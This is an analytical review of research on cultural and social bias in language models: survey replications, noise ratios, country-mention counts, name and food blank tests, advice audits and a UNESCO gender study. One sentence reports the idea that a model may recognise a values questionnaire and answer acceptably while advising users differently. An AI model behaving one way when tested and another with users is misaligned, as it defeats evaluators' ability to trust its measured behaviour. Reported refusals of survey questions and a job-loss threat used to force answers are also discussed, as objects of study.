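*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, published in August 2026 by An Duy Nguyen and Muhammad Aurangzeb Ahmad of the University of Washington, applies similar tests to the cultural map. Nguyen and Ahmad asked 12 models the map's ten questions and compared the models with 88 countries that had complete data. The models ranged from small ones that run on a laptop to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

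Each model received 30 versions of the opening sentence. These combined ten descriptions of the respondent, much like those of Tao and colleagues, with three tones. The standard tone only mentioned a survey question, the friendly one invited the model to share its honest thoughts, and the combative one told it to answer directly and decisively. Nguyen and Ahmad also repeated one version ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine the random part of a model's word choice. They then calculated a noise-to-signal ratio for each model on each question:

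ratio = (seed noise + wording noise) / spread between models

All three terms are standard deviations. Take Google's Gemma2-2B and the question of how important God is, on a scale from 1 to 10. Its answers had a standard deviation of 1.62 across seeds and 1.52 across wordings, while the average answers of the different models had a standard deviation of 1.90:

(1.62 + 1.52) / 1.90 = 1.65

A ratio above 1 means the noise in one model's answers exceeds the typical difference between models, so a single run of the questionnaire isn't enough to reliably distinguish that model from the others.

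The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of the 117 cases where it could be calculated (42%), and it exceeded 2 in 14 of those. The highest was 5.56, for the Arabic-language model AceGPT-7B on abortion. Larger models were not always steadier. GPT-4o's ratio exceeded 1 on six of the ten questions, while the smaller GPT-4o-mini's did so on only two.

The denominator behind the 42% figure is the spread between models, not between human cultures, so the figure does not mean that noise has spoiled 42% of what is known about models' values. Suppose all 12 models gave nearly the same answer about God, far from the average answer in Ghana. The spread between them would be tiny, so even slight noise would push the ratio above 1, even though the models clearly differed from Ghanaians. Homogeneity among models therefore makes each of them look less reliable. A test of cultural claims would need a denominator based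 on countries, like the 0.114 that Khan and colleagues used.

Wide disagreement between models can also hide how unsteady one model's answers are. When asked whether homosexuality is justifiable, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 25 of 29 rewordings differently from the first version. Its ratio was still only 0.57, because the models disagreed so much on this question.

Two other choices make the ratio higher than it might be. Nguyen and Ahmad add wording noise and seed noise together, which they describe as a conservative upper limit. If the two are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares, which lowers Gemma's ratio to 1.17. They also measured seed noise in the downloadable models at a temperature of 1, but placed those models on the map at a temperature of 0, where chance plays almost no part. With wording noise alone, Gemma's ratio would be 0.80.

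Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units on the map, almost the same as GPT-4o's average distance from the world's countries (2.42) in the study by Tao and colleagues. No change of tone moved Qwen2.5-3B by more than 0.11 units.

### A shared lean without exact positions

In the standard tone, all ten models with a position on the map leaned toward self-expression. Their horizontal coordinates ranged from 0.88 to 6.05, and anything above zero counts as self-expression.

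Only a large error would put a model in the wrong half of the map. Mistral-7B had a horizontal coordinate of 3.66, and even if its whole shift of 2.41 had been to the left, it would still have been at 1.25, in the right-hand half. Identifying the country a model most resembles requires far more precision. In Tao and colleagues' results, GPT-4o was only 0.01 closer to Finland than to Andorra, so a tiny shift could have changed its nearest neighbour. Ranking countries this finely is meaningless without an error margin, which studies of this kind rarely give.

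Agreement between models is further evidence of the lean. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side of the map, independently of the others, the chance of all ten falling on a given side would be 1 in 1,024. The real odds are harder to judge because several of these models come from the same developer and most have probably learned from much of the same text.

However, repetition can't remove an error that affects every model in the same way. All the questions were in English and required a bare number or letter. The friendly and combative tones both moved the group, on average, further towards self-expression and secular values, so a feature of the prompt can push many models in one direction. Nguyen and Ahmad therefore attribute the Western lean more to this questionnaire than to the models' training data. That goes slightly too far, because Atari and colleagues and Durmus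 and colleagues found a lean towards rich Western countries with hundreds of other questions, so these ten can't be the only cause. But those studies also used fixed answer options, so they can't rule out an effect of the format itself.

### Refusals as missing data

Llama 3.1-8B gave no usable answer about homosexuality or abortion in any of the 30 wordings, and AceGPT gave none about national pride. The map requires answers to all ten questions, so neither model could be placed on it.

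Nguyen and Ahmad left out refusals. This is better than counting a refusal as an answer that never varies, which would make the models that refuse most often look the most consistent. But the missing answers concern the subjects on which countries differ most, so a study that drops every model with missing answers describes only the models that answer questions on those subjects.

Refusals also depend on how the researcher asks, and a single sentence in the prompt can determine whether a model appears in a study's results. AceGPT failed to answer the question about national pride in all 30 runs that tested wording, but answered it in five of the ten that tested the effect of the random seed. GPT-4o answered the abortion question in 29 of 30 wordings that cast the model as a human being. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025), however, it was one of five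 models that refused some World Values Survey questions in all 20 attempts when the prompt gave them no identity. When told they were Chinese or American, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and ERNIE-4.5 answered, but GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 still left some questions unanswered.

Rewording a question to avoid refusals can make a model's answers noisier. Nguyen and Ahmad at first asked about "the role of God" because AceGPT often refused the survey's official wording. Their version was the noisiest of the ten questions, with a median ratio of 1.45. The median fell to 0.95 when they restored the official wording.

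### Models built for other cultures

Nguyen and Ahmad question the common explanation that the lean comes from training data. They argue that if it did, models trained for Chinese or Arabic speakers should be near countries where those languages are spoken on the map, but they are not.

AceGPT's answers provide almost no basis for placing it on the cultural map. As an illustration, the researchers filled in its missing answer on national pride with the middle of the scale, which put the model at about (0.5, 1.5), close to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe and far from any Arab country. They do not endorse that position, because it includes an answer the model never gave. Several of the other nine answers are also unreliable. AceGPT gave a valid reply about the importance of God in only 4 of the 30 wordings, and about happiness in only 6. All the questions were in English, although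 its developers meant the model for Arabic. Its failure to complete the questionnaire is not evidence of whether it would answer like people in Arab countries.

The Chinese models could at least be placed on the map, with Yi-6B and three sizes of Qwen2.5 all in the self-expression half. But Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B were 4.8 units apart, further than GPT-4o was from Jordan in Tao and colleagues' study. Because models in the same family can differ this much, it makes little sense to give Qwen a single position.

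Haslett and colleagues provide much better evidence on Chinese models. They compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people in the two countries, using two questionnaires. One was a set of 19 questions from the World Values Survey on whether acts such as divorce, euthanasia and casual sex are justifiable. The other was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 36 statements about care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. They gave the models every item 20 times in English and 20 times in Chinese, and adjusted the ratings so that a general tendency to choose high or low numbers would not be mistaken for a value.

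Every model that could be scored answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On the World Values Survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans exceeded their similarity to Chinese people by about 0.30, on a scale where 1 means an identical pattern of answers. This gap was only 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones. Asking the questions in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, made little difference.

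This makes a lean away from Chinese opinion hard to dismiss as noise. But the study compared only two populations, so it can't distinguish a lean towards American opinion from a lean towards opinion in rich countries generally. Much of the gap on the World Values Survey came from questions about homosexuality, casual sex, corporal punishment and claiming benefits without entitlement. On the first two at least, people in many rich countries would probably differ from Chinese respondents in the same direction. On the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese ratings were slightly closer to those of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people, though the models' ratings leaned towards the Americans much more strongly.

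*Calibrated to Whom?* (Asseri and Asseri, 2026) avoided refusals by testing JEV, a model that returns a probability for every answer option instead of writing text. The study posed Hofstede's 24 questions in English and Arabic, using eight formulations of the request, either with one of 12 Saudi or 12 matching American personas or without a persona. In all eight formulations, switching from an American to a Saudi persona moved the answers in the direction of the real difference between the countries. The size and pattern of the change were much less accurate, mainly because the model reversed the difference on long-term orientation. Without a persona, its answers were closer to those of its American personas than to those of its Saudi ones.

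### Forced choices and free answers

Most survey studies require the model to choose one of the listed options, a constraint chatbot users seldom impose. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, examined this practice with the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements on subjects from taxes to sex. People choose one of four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option, and receive a position on two axes, left to right and libertarian to authoritarian. Of 12 earlier studies that gave the test to language models, ten instructed the models to pick an option.

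Studies that force a model to choose an answer don't show how it responds when it is free not to choose. Röttger and colleagues removed the instruction to choose and tested ten models from 2023. Four never gave a valid answer, and the most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, gave one for 75.8% of the statements. In a sample of 100 invalid answers, the models said they could not hold an opinion in 95, gave arguments for both sides in 63, and refused outright in only 6.

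The wording used to force an answer also mattered. Adding "or I will lose my job" to the instruction made one version of GPT-3.5 more compliant, but Llama 2 models stopped answering. GPT-4 gave few or no valid answers whatever the threat. Models also contradicted themselves when the team replaced a question such as "What is your opinion?" with a close paraphrase. GPT-3.5 switched between agreeing and disagreeing on 23 of the 62 statements, and its position on the test's chart moved further than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Both GPT-3.5 and Mistral still stayed in the left-libertarian quarter every time. Answers changed again when the team let models respond in their own words.

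Khan and colleagues found an even sharper effect when they asked GPT-4o whether it would rather save a person from one country or another, for every pairing of 11 countries. On a four-point scale with no middle, it favoured some countries over others. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had reported a similar preference in GPT-4o in 2025, based on choices between two options. But when Khan and colleagues added "no preference" as a fifth option, the model chose it every time. This makes the ranking poor evidence of a deeply held value. It doesn't rule out a real preference, because a model may have learned to call all lives equal and still favour one country when it has to decide.

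Some researchers defend fixed answer options. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) concedes that the Political Compass Test misses much of what a model would say in its own words, but keeps it as a practical way to compare many models. It cites work by David Rozado, who found that models leaned the same way politically across different tests. This consistency is evidence of the direction of the lean only on questionnaires of this kind, since tests with the same format can share the same distortion.

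One such distortion is a tendency to agree with whatever a statement says. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a study by Meyer and colleagues of 56 models and 29 psychological questionnaires. Some of the statements express a trait and others its opposite. People who agree with the first kind tend to disagree with the second (correlations between −0.69 and −0.82), but models that agreed with the first kind tended to agree with the second as well (correlations between 0.61 and 0.81). This tendency can make a model appear to have a coherent profile if most of the statements are worded in the same direction.

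### A test that ranks models

Didenko and colleagues tried to build a more robust test, GYROval, by replacing survey questions with 224 short scenarios. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios and three experts screened them. Each scenario offers two defensible courses of action, one closer to secular or emancipative values and the other closer to religious values or obedience. There is one scenario for each combination of seven themes (such as family and work), eight values and four roles: adviser, agent acting for a user, someone choosing on another's behalf, and judge of another person's behaviour. A model's score is the share of its answers on the secular or emancipative side.

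The team gave the test to 20 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and several Russian ones, and checked whether the models kept the same rank order when circumstances changed. They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W, which is 1 if the order never changes. Across the four roles, W was 0.74 for emancipative values and 0.51 for secular ones, compared with an average of 0.25 for random rankings. For the 11 models tested in both English and Russian, rankings agreed more closely between the two languages than across the roles.

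Beating chance is a modest achievement, though, and the models' ranking was stable only at the top and bottom. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was first or second in every role on both axes, but T-Lite, a Russian model, ranged from 4th to 19th on emancipative values. Scores also varied, with models choosing the secular or emancipative option 57% of the time when acting as agents and 80% when judging someone else's behaviour. A claim like "this model chooses emancipative values 70% of the time" is therefore meaningless without a description of the roles and themes in the test.

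The design does not rule out the problems that most weakened other studies. Didenko and colleagues used a single prompt template, so the test cannot show whether different wording would change the models' ranking. They also kept the two options in a fixed order. The secular or emancipative option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios where they could automatically identify which option was which. A model that tends to pick the second option would therefore look more secular and emancipative than it is. They report that a pilot study found no substantial effect of order, but its records lack the details needed to check this. No people took the test, so it can compare models with one another but not with a country's population.

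The same team reviewed 14 earlier instruments and found a reported reliability statistic for only three. One of the largest recent studies in the review, by Zhang and Han (2026), gave the 57 items of the Schwartz Value Survey, a standard questionnaire on basic values, to 30 models from ten developers and collected more than 50,000 answers. Repeating the questions in this way reduces random noise but cannot correct an effect of the format.

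Even a perfectly consistent survey answer might have little to do with what a model does in other situations. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Kovač and colleagues in which the values models expressed correlated below 0.3 with their behaviour in a donation task. In STONIC, another study they review, the median correlation between a model's questionnaire answers and its free-text responses to everyday situations was 0.04.

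## Whose culture models assume in free text and advice

A model's questionnaire answers are a poor guide to what it writes elsewhere, so some researchers study its ordinary writing instead. People use chatbots for stories, ideas and advice, and a cultural default can affect all of these even when no one asks about values. The independent researcher Jeripity Venkata (2026) adds in *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* that a model may detect a values questionnaire and give acceptable answers that don't match its advice to users.

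Free text has no answer options to tally, so each study needs some way to turn it into numbers. The simplest is to count the countries that the answers mention. Another is to leave a blank in a sentence and compare how likely a model is to fill it with a local name or a Western one. Advice may contain no names, so researchers rate it on a scale, for instance from collectivist (putting the family or group first) to individualist (putting the person's own wishes first).

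The rater is often another language model, known as a judge. A judge can grade thousands of answers cheaply, but it may have the same cultural blind spots as the model it grades. *JuICE* (2026) tests whether judge models detect cultural errors, using 1,050 stories, ideas and pieces of advice about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh.

### Japan as the favourite example

Fernandez de Landa, Perez-Almendros and Camacho-Collados (2026), in *Why are all LLMs Obsessed with Japanese Culture?*, counted the countries that models referred to when answering questions that named no place. They drafted 1,320 questions with GPT-5.1, covering 66 subjects from jewellery to labour law, and removed accidental references to places by hand. A typical question was "What sacred texts are studied (in region/place)?", and the instructions let the model choose the place. Eight models from 2024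 and 2025, including GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, answered every question in 24 languages. GPT-4o mini then listed up to five places per answer. In a check of 264 answers in four languages, it identified the country correctly 98% of the time.

Answers mostly referred to countries where the language of the question is official. These countries accounted for between 43% and 78% of mentions, depending on the model. Across all the models, the share was lowest for questions in English (31%) and highest for those in Assamese (83%), a language of north-east India. Luo and colleagues saw a different pattern in early 2023, when ChatGPT gave almost the same account of Buddhism in every language.

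When the team excluded these home countries, Japan led in five models and the United States in two, and one model had a tie. Japan also led in seven of the 11 broad subject areas, followed by the United States, India, China and France, according to *AI也沉迷動漫？* (吳, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the study.

Setting home countries aside treats the two leaders unequally, because it removes the United States from the English answers but leaves Japan in them. Japan was ahead in English even without this adjustment, with 2,893 answers mentioning it and 2,028 mentioning the United States. Its lead was proportionally smaller in the 22 languages other than English and Japanese, where 10,368 answers mentioned Japan and 8,782 mentioned the United States. Each country was ahead in 11 of these languages, and most of Japan's overall lead came from Chinese and Russian. "Obsessed" is a fair word for the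 English answers, but in other languages, such as Swahili, Persian and Korean, the models chose the United States more often.

Models rarely pick Britain when a prompt leaves the country open. Counting only answers in languages that are not official in the country named, Britain appeared in an average of 87 answers out of 10,560, compared with 577 for Japan and 414 for the United States. India, China, France, Italy and Germany also came ahead of Britain. These counts rule out the simplest version of the Anglo-American account, in which a model always picks America or Britain for such prompts.

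However, a model can choose Japan and still write from an American standpoint. The questions required an example of a culture, and an American travel writer might also choose Japan, because so much is written about it in English and its customs look distinctive from outside. Fernandez de Landa and colleagues counted the places but did not assess how the answers described them. Mor-Lan and colleagues asked a different kind of question, about things like emergency phone numbers, and did find American answers. A model may therefore favour one country as an example but assume its users live in another.

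English answers also named a wider range of countries and regions than Assamese ones, 157 compared with 41. Across the 24 languages, this number rose with a language's share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages that developers use for training (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 means an identical order). The team reads this as a lack of cultural variety in languages with little training data, but it partly reflects how often answers mention the home country. If 83% of them do, few are left in which any other country could appear. An Assamese speaker who asks about weddings may also be happy to read about weddings in India.

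### What tuning did to the choice of country

The same study compared eight base models from the Llama 3.1, Gemma 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 families with the versions their developers had tuned to act as assistants. All the questions were in English. Since base models don't reliably follow instructions, the team first showed them a few sample questions and answers, and discarded replies that only repeated a country from the samples. The table gives the average number of answers, out of 1,320, that mentioned each country.

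| | Japan | United States | India | China | France | Britain | No usable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base models | 148 | 299 | 146 | 70 | 53 | 41 | 243 |
| Tuned models | 341 | 343 | 92 | 97 | 23 | 39 | 13 |

Fernandez de Landa and colleagues conclude that tuning pushes models towards both Japan and the United States. Their figures support this for Japan, where mentions rose in all eight models. Mentions of the United States rose in four models and fell in the other four, and the rise in the average disappears after accounting for missing answers. Base models mentioned the United States in 28% of the questions they answered, and tuned models in 26%. Japan's share rose from 14% to 26%.

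The team also suggests that tuning overrides a model's national origin, because Qwen, a Chinese model, also moved towards Japan. But mentions of China rose in all three Qwen models, from 32 to 310 in the smallest, and fell in all five others. Qwen's tuning therefore seems to have added a Chinese lean to the Japanese lean it shares with the other models.

Tuned models named more countries on average than base models (149 compared with 116), but their mentions were less evenly spread. The study's evenness score, which is 1 when every country on a model's list gets an equal number of mentions, fell from 0.73 to 0.65. Many countries appeared once or twice while a few received most of the mentions, a concentration that a simple count of countries would miss.

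To find out when the change happens, the team studied OLMo, a family of open models whose developers also publish versions from partway through post-training. The biggest shift came in the first step, supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from chosen example answers. In OLMo-3-7B, mentions of Japan rose from 35 to 395, while those of the United States rose only from 186 to 212. In the older OLMo-2-7B, mentions of the United States rose from 97 to 520 and those of Japan only from 64 to 130. Later training changed these numbers much less. The example answers therefore appear to have a large effect on which countries a model mentions, and they don't always favour the same one.

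Comparing a base model with a chatbot is awkward because the two need different prompts. The team checked this by giving three tuned OLMo models the base models' prompt. The results changed, especially for the smaller models, but Japan and the United States remained prominent. The comparison is also difficult for OLMo-3-7B because its base version gave no usable answer to 608 of the 1,320 questions. Counting only the questions answered, Japan's share still rose from 5% to 32% after tuning.

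### Arab and Asian names in the blank

Counting country names misses answers that are culturally specific but don't mention one, such as a sentence about lasagne. Tests of cultural items address this by using lists of names, dishes and drinks that people have sorted by culture.

Naous, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Having Beer after Prayer?*, built CAMeL, the first large test of this kind for Arabic. It contains 20,368 Arab or Western items, taken from Wikidata and web pages, in eight categories including first names, food, clothing and places of worship. The team also took 628 sentences from Twitter posts, because they wanted language that people really use instead of reworded survey questions, and replaced the original item in each with a blank. In 250 of the sentences, only an Arab item fits the blank, as when someone boasts of their Arab cooking and says what they made that day. An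 item from any culture fits the other 378.

"Having Beer after Prayer?" takes its title from a sentence about going for a drink after prayer. The researchers tested several models, including GPT-4 and JAIS-Chat, a model built for Arabic, and the completions included alcoholic drinks even though the sentence mentioned Islamic prayer. The researchers point out that going for a drink in the Arab world usually means coffee or tea.

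They also had models write stories about characters with Arab or Western names, a method that UNESCO's 2024 study applied to gender and other subjects. For each adjective, they divided its odds of appearing in stories with Western names by its odds in stories with Arab names. "Wealthy" was more typical of the Western stories and "poor" of the Arab ones, which often opened with a character born into a poor and modest family. The models had picked up the right setting for these stories, which were in Arabic and had characters with Arab names, but they stereotyped the characters. A test of whether a model names the right country would not have caught this.

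All 16 models in that study predate 2025, and several were small text classifiers. *Camellia* (Naous, Savit and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to nine Asian languages, including Chinese, Korean, Urdu and Hindi. Native speakers labelled 19,530 items as Western or as belonging to the Asian culture in question, and the team collected 2,173 sentences from social media. The team tested Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen2.5 72B, Aya Expanse 32B and Gemma 3 27B.

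One of the Korean sentences means "When I go to Korea, I absolutely have to try ___", with a verb that calls for a drink. The team didn't ask the model to fill the blank. They inserted Korean and Western drinks one at a time and recorded the probability that the model gave to each. They then compared every Western drink with every Korean one:

score = pairs in which the Western item is more likely / all pairs

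For example, using invented numbers, a model might give a probability of 4% to makgeolli (rice wine), 0.5% to sikhye (a sweet rice drink), 1% to espresso and 0.2% to lemonade. Espresso is more likely than sikhye but less likely than makgeolli, and lemonade is less likely than both. The Western drink is more likely in one of the four pairs, so the score is 25%. In the real test, each sentence had 50 items from each side, or 2,500 pairs.

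In sentences that only suited a local item, the score was mostly between 30% and 40%. A score of 50% would mean no preference, so the models favoured local items overall. Naous and colleagues still describe this as a struggle to tell Asian from Western items, because a model that understood the sentence should score close to zero. The score doesn't show how often the models would write something inappropriate. In the made-up example, makgeolli is the model's first choice, and the model scores 25% only because a famous Western drink ranks above an obscure Korean one.

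The test's scoring of long names adds some noise. Models read and write text in pieces called tokens, and the team scored a name with several tokens by multiplying their probabilities. Each extra token lowers the score, so a long name can score lower than a short one for reasons unrelated to culture.

*Camellia* also tested sentences that would suit any culture, such as "I'm definitely eating ___ today". The scores were only slightly higher than for sentences that mention Korea, though mentioning Korea should have made Western items much less likely. This comparison avoids most of the difficulties above, because the same kinds of items and the same arithmetic apply to both kinds of sentence. It is the paper's most convincing result, and it is about insensitivity to context more than a preference for the West.

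The models differed partly in line with their origins. Qwen did best in Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Llama and Gemma were more likely to classify a sentence as negative when it contained a Western item, while Qwen often classified sentences with Asian items as positive, particularly in Indian languages. When the models had to find a name or dish in a paragraph, they usually did better with local items than with Western ones. In Japanese, the gap for Qwen was 19 percentage points. The exceptions were Vietnamese and Urdu, where Llama and Qwen did better with Western items. In the earlier CAMeL study, most models were better at recognising Western names and places. The tasks and languages differ, so the two studies don't establish a trend, but the newer results don't show a general Western advantage.

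Neither test can detect a specifically American or British bias. *Camellia* counts anything from Europe, the United States, Canada or Mexico as Western, and leaves out Australia. A model that always preferred Italian food would get the same score as one that always preferred hamburgers.

### Advice on family and work

Advice is closer to what critics worry about, because a chatbot that tells someone whether to leave a marriage has to weigh one good against another. Jeripity Venkata wrote ten dilemmas in which a person's own wishes conflict with what others expect. In one, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad but ageing parents who need support. In another, a newly married woman's husband wants her to give up her job. Each ends with the question "What should I do?"

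The audit gave the dilemmas to Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as if from users in ten countries. For the United States, the prompts were in English and named no country. For the other nine, the models received each dilemma in three versions: in the country's language, in that language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and in English with the same sentence. Two judge models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly collectivist) to 5 (strongly individualist), and the audit uses the average of the two ratings.

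The audit then subtracts a survey anchor, the country's average answer to one World Values Survey question, converted to the same scale of 1 to 5. A positive gap means the advice was more individualist than the anchor. The gap averaged +0.76 overall, with +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. It was +1.85 for Nigeria and +0.82 for India, and only Japan's was negative, at −0.43. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models push Western individualism on most users but treat Japanese users according to an outdated stereotype of Japan as a group-minded society.

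Subtracting the anchor is the weakest step in the audit. The audit identifies its survey questions by number, but most of these numbers belong to other questions in the World Values Survey questionnaire.

| Number | Subject according to the audit | Subject in the questionnaire | Dilemmas compared with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q6 | Religion | Importance of religion | Seeing a therapist; missing a religious event |
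| Q31 | Obedience | Whether men make better business executives | Moving abroad; reporting a relative |
| Q45 | Divorce | Whether greater respect for authority would be good | Arranged marriage; unhappy marriage |
| Q71 | Authority | Confidence in the government | Leaving a degree; challenging a manager; questioning a doctor |
| Q75 | Gender roles | Confidence in universities | Working after marriage |

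Only the first row matches. If the audit used the data under these numbers, it compared eight of its ten dilemmas with unrelated questions. For example, advice to a wife about her career would then count as too individualist for India based on how much Indians trust universities.

The anchors suggest that the audit used the wrong data, rather than just misreporting the question numbers. In the American data released by the World Values Survey (2024), 1,438 people thought greater respect for authority would be a good thing (coded 1), 828 didn't mind (2) and 314 thought it would be bad (3). The average is 1.56, which the audit's formula converts to 2.13, close to its American anchor of 2.10 for "divorce". Another sign is that the "divorce" anchor makes Germans look far more conservative about divorce than South Koreans. The data files use the same numbering as the questionnaire, and the German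 one from the World Values Survey (2023) also lists Q75 as confidence in universities.

The match for Q45 isn't proof, because the anchors can't all come from the formula as the audit describes it. Japan's anchor is exactly 5.00, the end of the scale, on both "divorce" and religion. A national average can only be that high if everybody gives the same answer, so the audit probably rescaled the results to fit the range between countries.

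Such extreme anchors partly determine the result. Advice can't score above 5, so Japan's gap could not be positive on the four dilemmas with an anchor of 5.00. Jeripity Venkata repeated the Japanese calculation without the three dilemmas about marriage and women's work, and the gap grew slightly, to −0.48. But that calculation still included the two dilemmas with the religion anchor.

Before any subtraction, the advice scores look quite different from the gaps. The next table shows the scores averaged over the three models and all prompt versions, and the anchors averaged over the ten dilemmas.

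| Country | Advice score | Survey anchor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nigeria | 3.91 | 2.05 | +1.9 |
| Russia | 3.96 | 2.76 | +1.2 |
| China | 3.65 | 2.50 | +1.2 |
| Brazil | 4.13 | 3.24 | +0.9 |
| India | 3.04 | 2.22 | +0.8 |
| Germany | 4.22 | 3.51 | +0.7 |
| United States | 4.23 | 3.58 | +0.7 |
| South Korea | 3.87 | 3.34 | +0.5 |
| Mexico | 3.69 | 3.52 | +0.2 |
| Japan | 3.68 | 4.11 | −0.4 |

Nigeria and Japan are at opposite ends of the table, yet the advice for them differed by only 0.23 points. Nearly all of the difference between their positions comes from the anchors, which are 2.06 points apart. The advice for India was the least individualist of all, more than a point below the advice for Americans, although the audit presents India as one of its two worst cases. India's gap is also smaller than those of Russia, China and Brazil.

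Nigeria's figure has another flaw. The Nigerian prompts are in English, so in a third of the cases the model received an English question that named no country, exactly as in the American version, and nothing in the question showed that the user was Nigerian. Without the answers to those questions, the gap would still be about 1.7.

Even with the right survey questions, a national average would be a doubtful standard for advice. In the dilemma about therapy, a person has had severe anxiety for almost a year, a doctor has recommended a therapist, and the family objects out of shame. Nigeria's anchor for this dilemma is 1.09, because religion is very important to most Nigerians. To match it, a model would have to firmly tell the person to put the family's wishes first, which few counsellors would do, including in Nigeria. Someone who writes to a chatbot about a family conflict is also not an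 average citizen, and several of the dilemmas make the person's own wishes clear. For example, the woman choosing between her job and her husband's wishes says she doesn't want to give up her career.

Two judge models rated the advice as leaning towards the individual for users from every country except India, where it was almost exactly balanced. When the language stayed the same, stating the country made the advice slightly less individualist, lowering the nine-country average from 3.94 to 3.74. The judges agreed only moderately (a correlation of 0.575), and no human rated any of the answers. The audit also didn't collect advice from people, so it can't show whether a friend, a priest or a counsellor in the same country would have answered differently.

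*Cultural Authenticity* (2026) compares models' descriptions of countries with what people from those countries said were the most important parts of their own culture. One Brazilian named family, education and financial difficulty, another named accents, and a French respondent named baguettes, berets and snails. Such replies are harder to average than survey scores, but they do answer the study's question. As the French reply shows, people can also describe their own country in clichés.

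### A word that models define correctly and then misuse

Gareth Barkin, an anthropologist at the University of Puget Sound who has studied Indonesia for more than 30 years, describes in Asia Times how he questioned ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English and Indonesian. He read the answers closely and did not use a scale. One of his subjects was the Indonesian word *malu*. Dictionaries translate it as shame or embarrassment, but anthropologists describe something more social, an awareness of one's place among other people. A person may feel *malu* after speaking out of turn in front of elders, or because a relative's behaviour reflects badly on the household, and Indonesians regard it as something to cultivate.

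The models mentioned this social side when Barkin asked for a definition of *malu*, but all three treated it as private shame when he used the word in a scenario without asking what it meant. In one typical answer, the model called it a normal emotional reaction and recommended self-reflection and building confidence. This resembles the pumpkin example from Veselovsky and colleagues, in which GPT-4o had also learned something that it didn't use by default. Here, though, the gap affects the advice, since someone who is *malu* because of what a brother did may need to repair relations with the neighbours, which self-confidence exercises won't do.

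He found something similar with *pendidikan*, the Indonesian word for education. The answers focused on personal development, critical thinking and preparation for work, and mostly left out the ethical discipline that Indonesian schooling has traditionally emphasized.

Close reading can catch faults that the other methods would miss. An answer about *malu* that was in perfect Indonesian, mentioned Jakarta and gave every character an Indonesian name would pass a count of countries or a test of local names. But Barkin doesn't report how many answers he read or how many fitted the pattern, and a single expert chose the words and interpreted the replies. Barkin also calls the underlying outlook American, although self-reflection and confidence-building are standard in popular psychology well beyond the United States.

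Barkin makes an exception for Chinese models such as DeepSeek and Qwen. He writes that they tend to recommend silence or indirect phrasing in a workplace disagreement, whereas Western models recommend a direct, private correction. This fits poorly with the survey evidence from Haslett and colleagues, in which Chinese models answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. Both could be right, since the survey asked about subjects such as divorce and casual sex, and a model's answers may reflect different cultural norms when the subject is work. The difference between Chinese and Western models' workplace advice may also be smaller than Barkin suggests. In Jeripity Venkata's audit, when a user was certain that a manager had made a mistake, all three American models tended to advise the user to be cautious and defer to the manager.

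## The 2024 UNESCO study of gender, homophobic and racial bias

Most of the research so far examines which country's values or customs a model treats as normal, but some examines how models portray groups of people. A well-known example is *Challenging systematic prejudices* (2024), a 20-page brief that UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, released for International Women's Day. UNESCO produced it with IRCAI, an AI research centre in Ljubljana that works under UNESCO's auspices. The research was led from University College London, and Daniel van Niekerk is the first-named author.

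The study covers OpenAI's GPT-2, Meta's Llama 2, and GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model then behind the free version of ChatGPT. In one test, the team examined which words a model associates with men's and women's names. In another, models completed sentences about women or gay people, and the team scored the results for regard, meaning how respectful a text is toward its subject. The models also wrote stories about people of different genders and cultures, and the team compared how varied the stories were.

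### Names and the words that go with them

Association tests come from psychology. In the Implicit Association Test, people sort words by pressing one of two keys. If someone answers faster when "women" shares a key with "family" than when it shares one with "career", psychologists infer that the person links women with family.

Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted this test for chatbots. They gave a model a shuffled list of words and told it to write one of two names or labels after each. The score adds up two shares:

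score = share of the first group of words given the stereotyped label + the same share for the second group − 1

In one answer, GPT-4 had to write "girl" or "boy" after 14 school subjects. It wrote "girl" after five of the seven humanities and "boy" after five of the seven sciences:

5/7 + 5/7 − 1 = 0.43

A model that always followed the stereotype would score 1, and one that always reversed it would score −1.

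In UNESCO's own association test, a recent model was significantly more likely to link women's names with words such as "home", "family" and "children", and men's names with "business", "salary" and "career".

A high score on a test like Bai and colleagues' shows that a model's preference is consistent, but not necessarily strong. The model has to pick one label, so even a very slight preference could put "Julia" after every word about the home. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) summarizes a long-running dispute about the human test. Some psychologists think the test measures a person's attitudes, and others think it measures associations the person has picked up from their surroundings. The second interpretation suits language models, since they learn from patterns in text.

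Short tests of bias also predict little about bias in longer writing. *Bias in Language Models* (2024) compared three short tests of gender and occupation with three realistic tasks: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users and English exercises. Among seven tuned models, the least biased on the short tests was also the least biased on the realistic tasks no more often than would be expected by chance.

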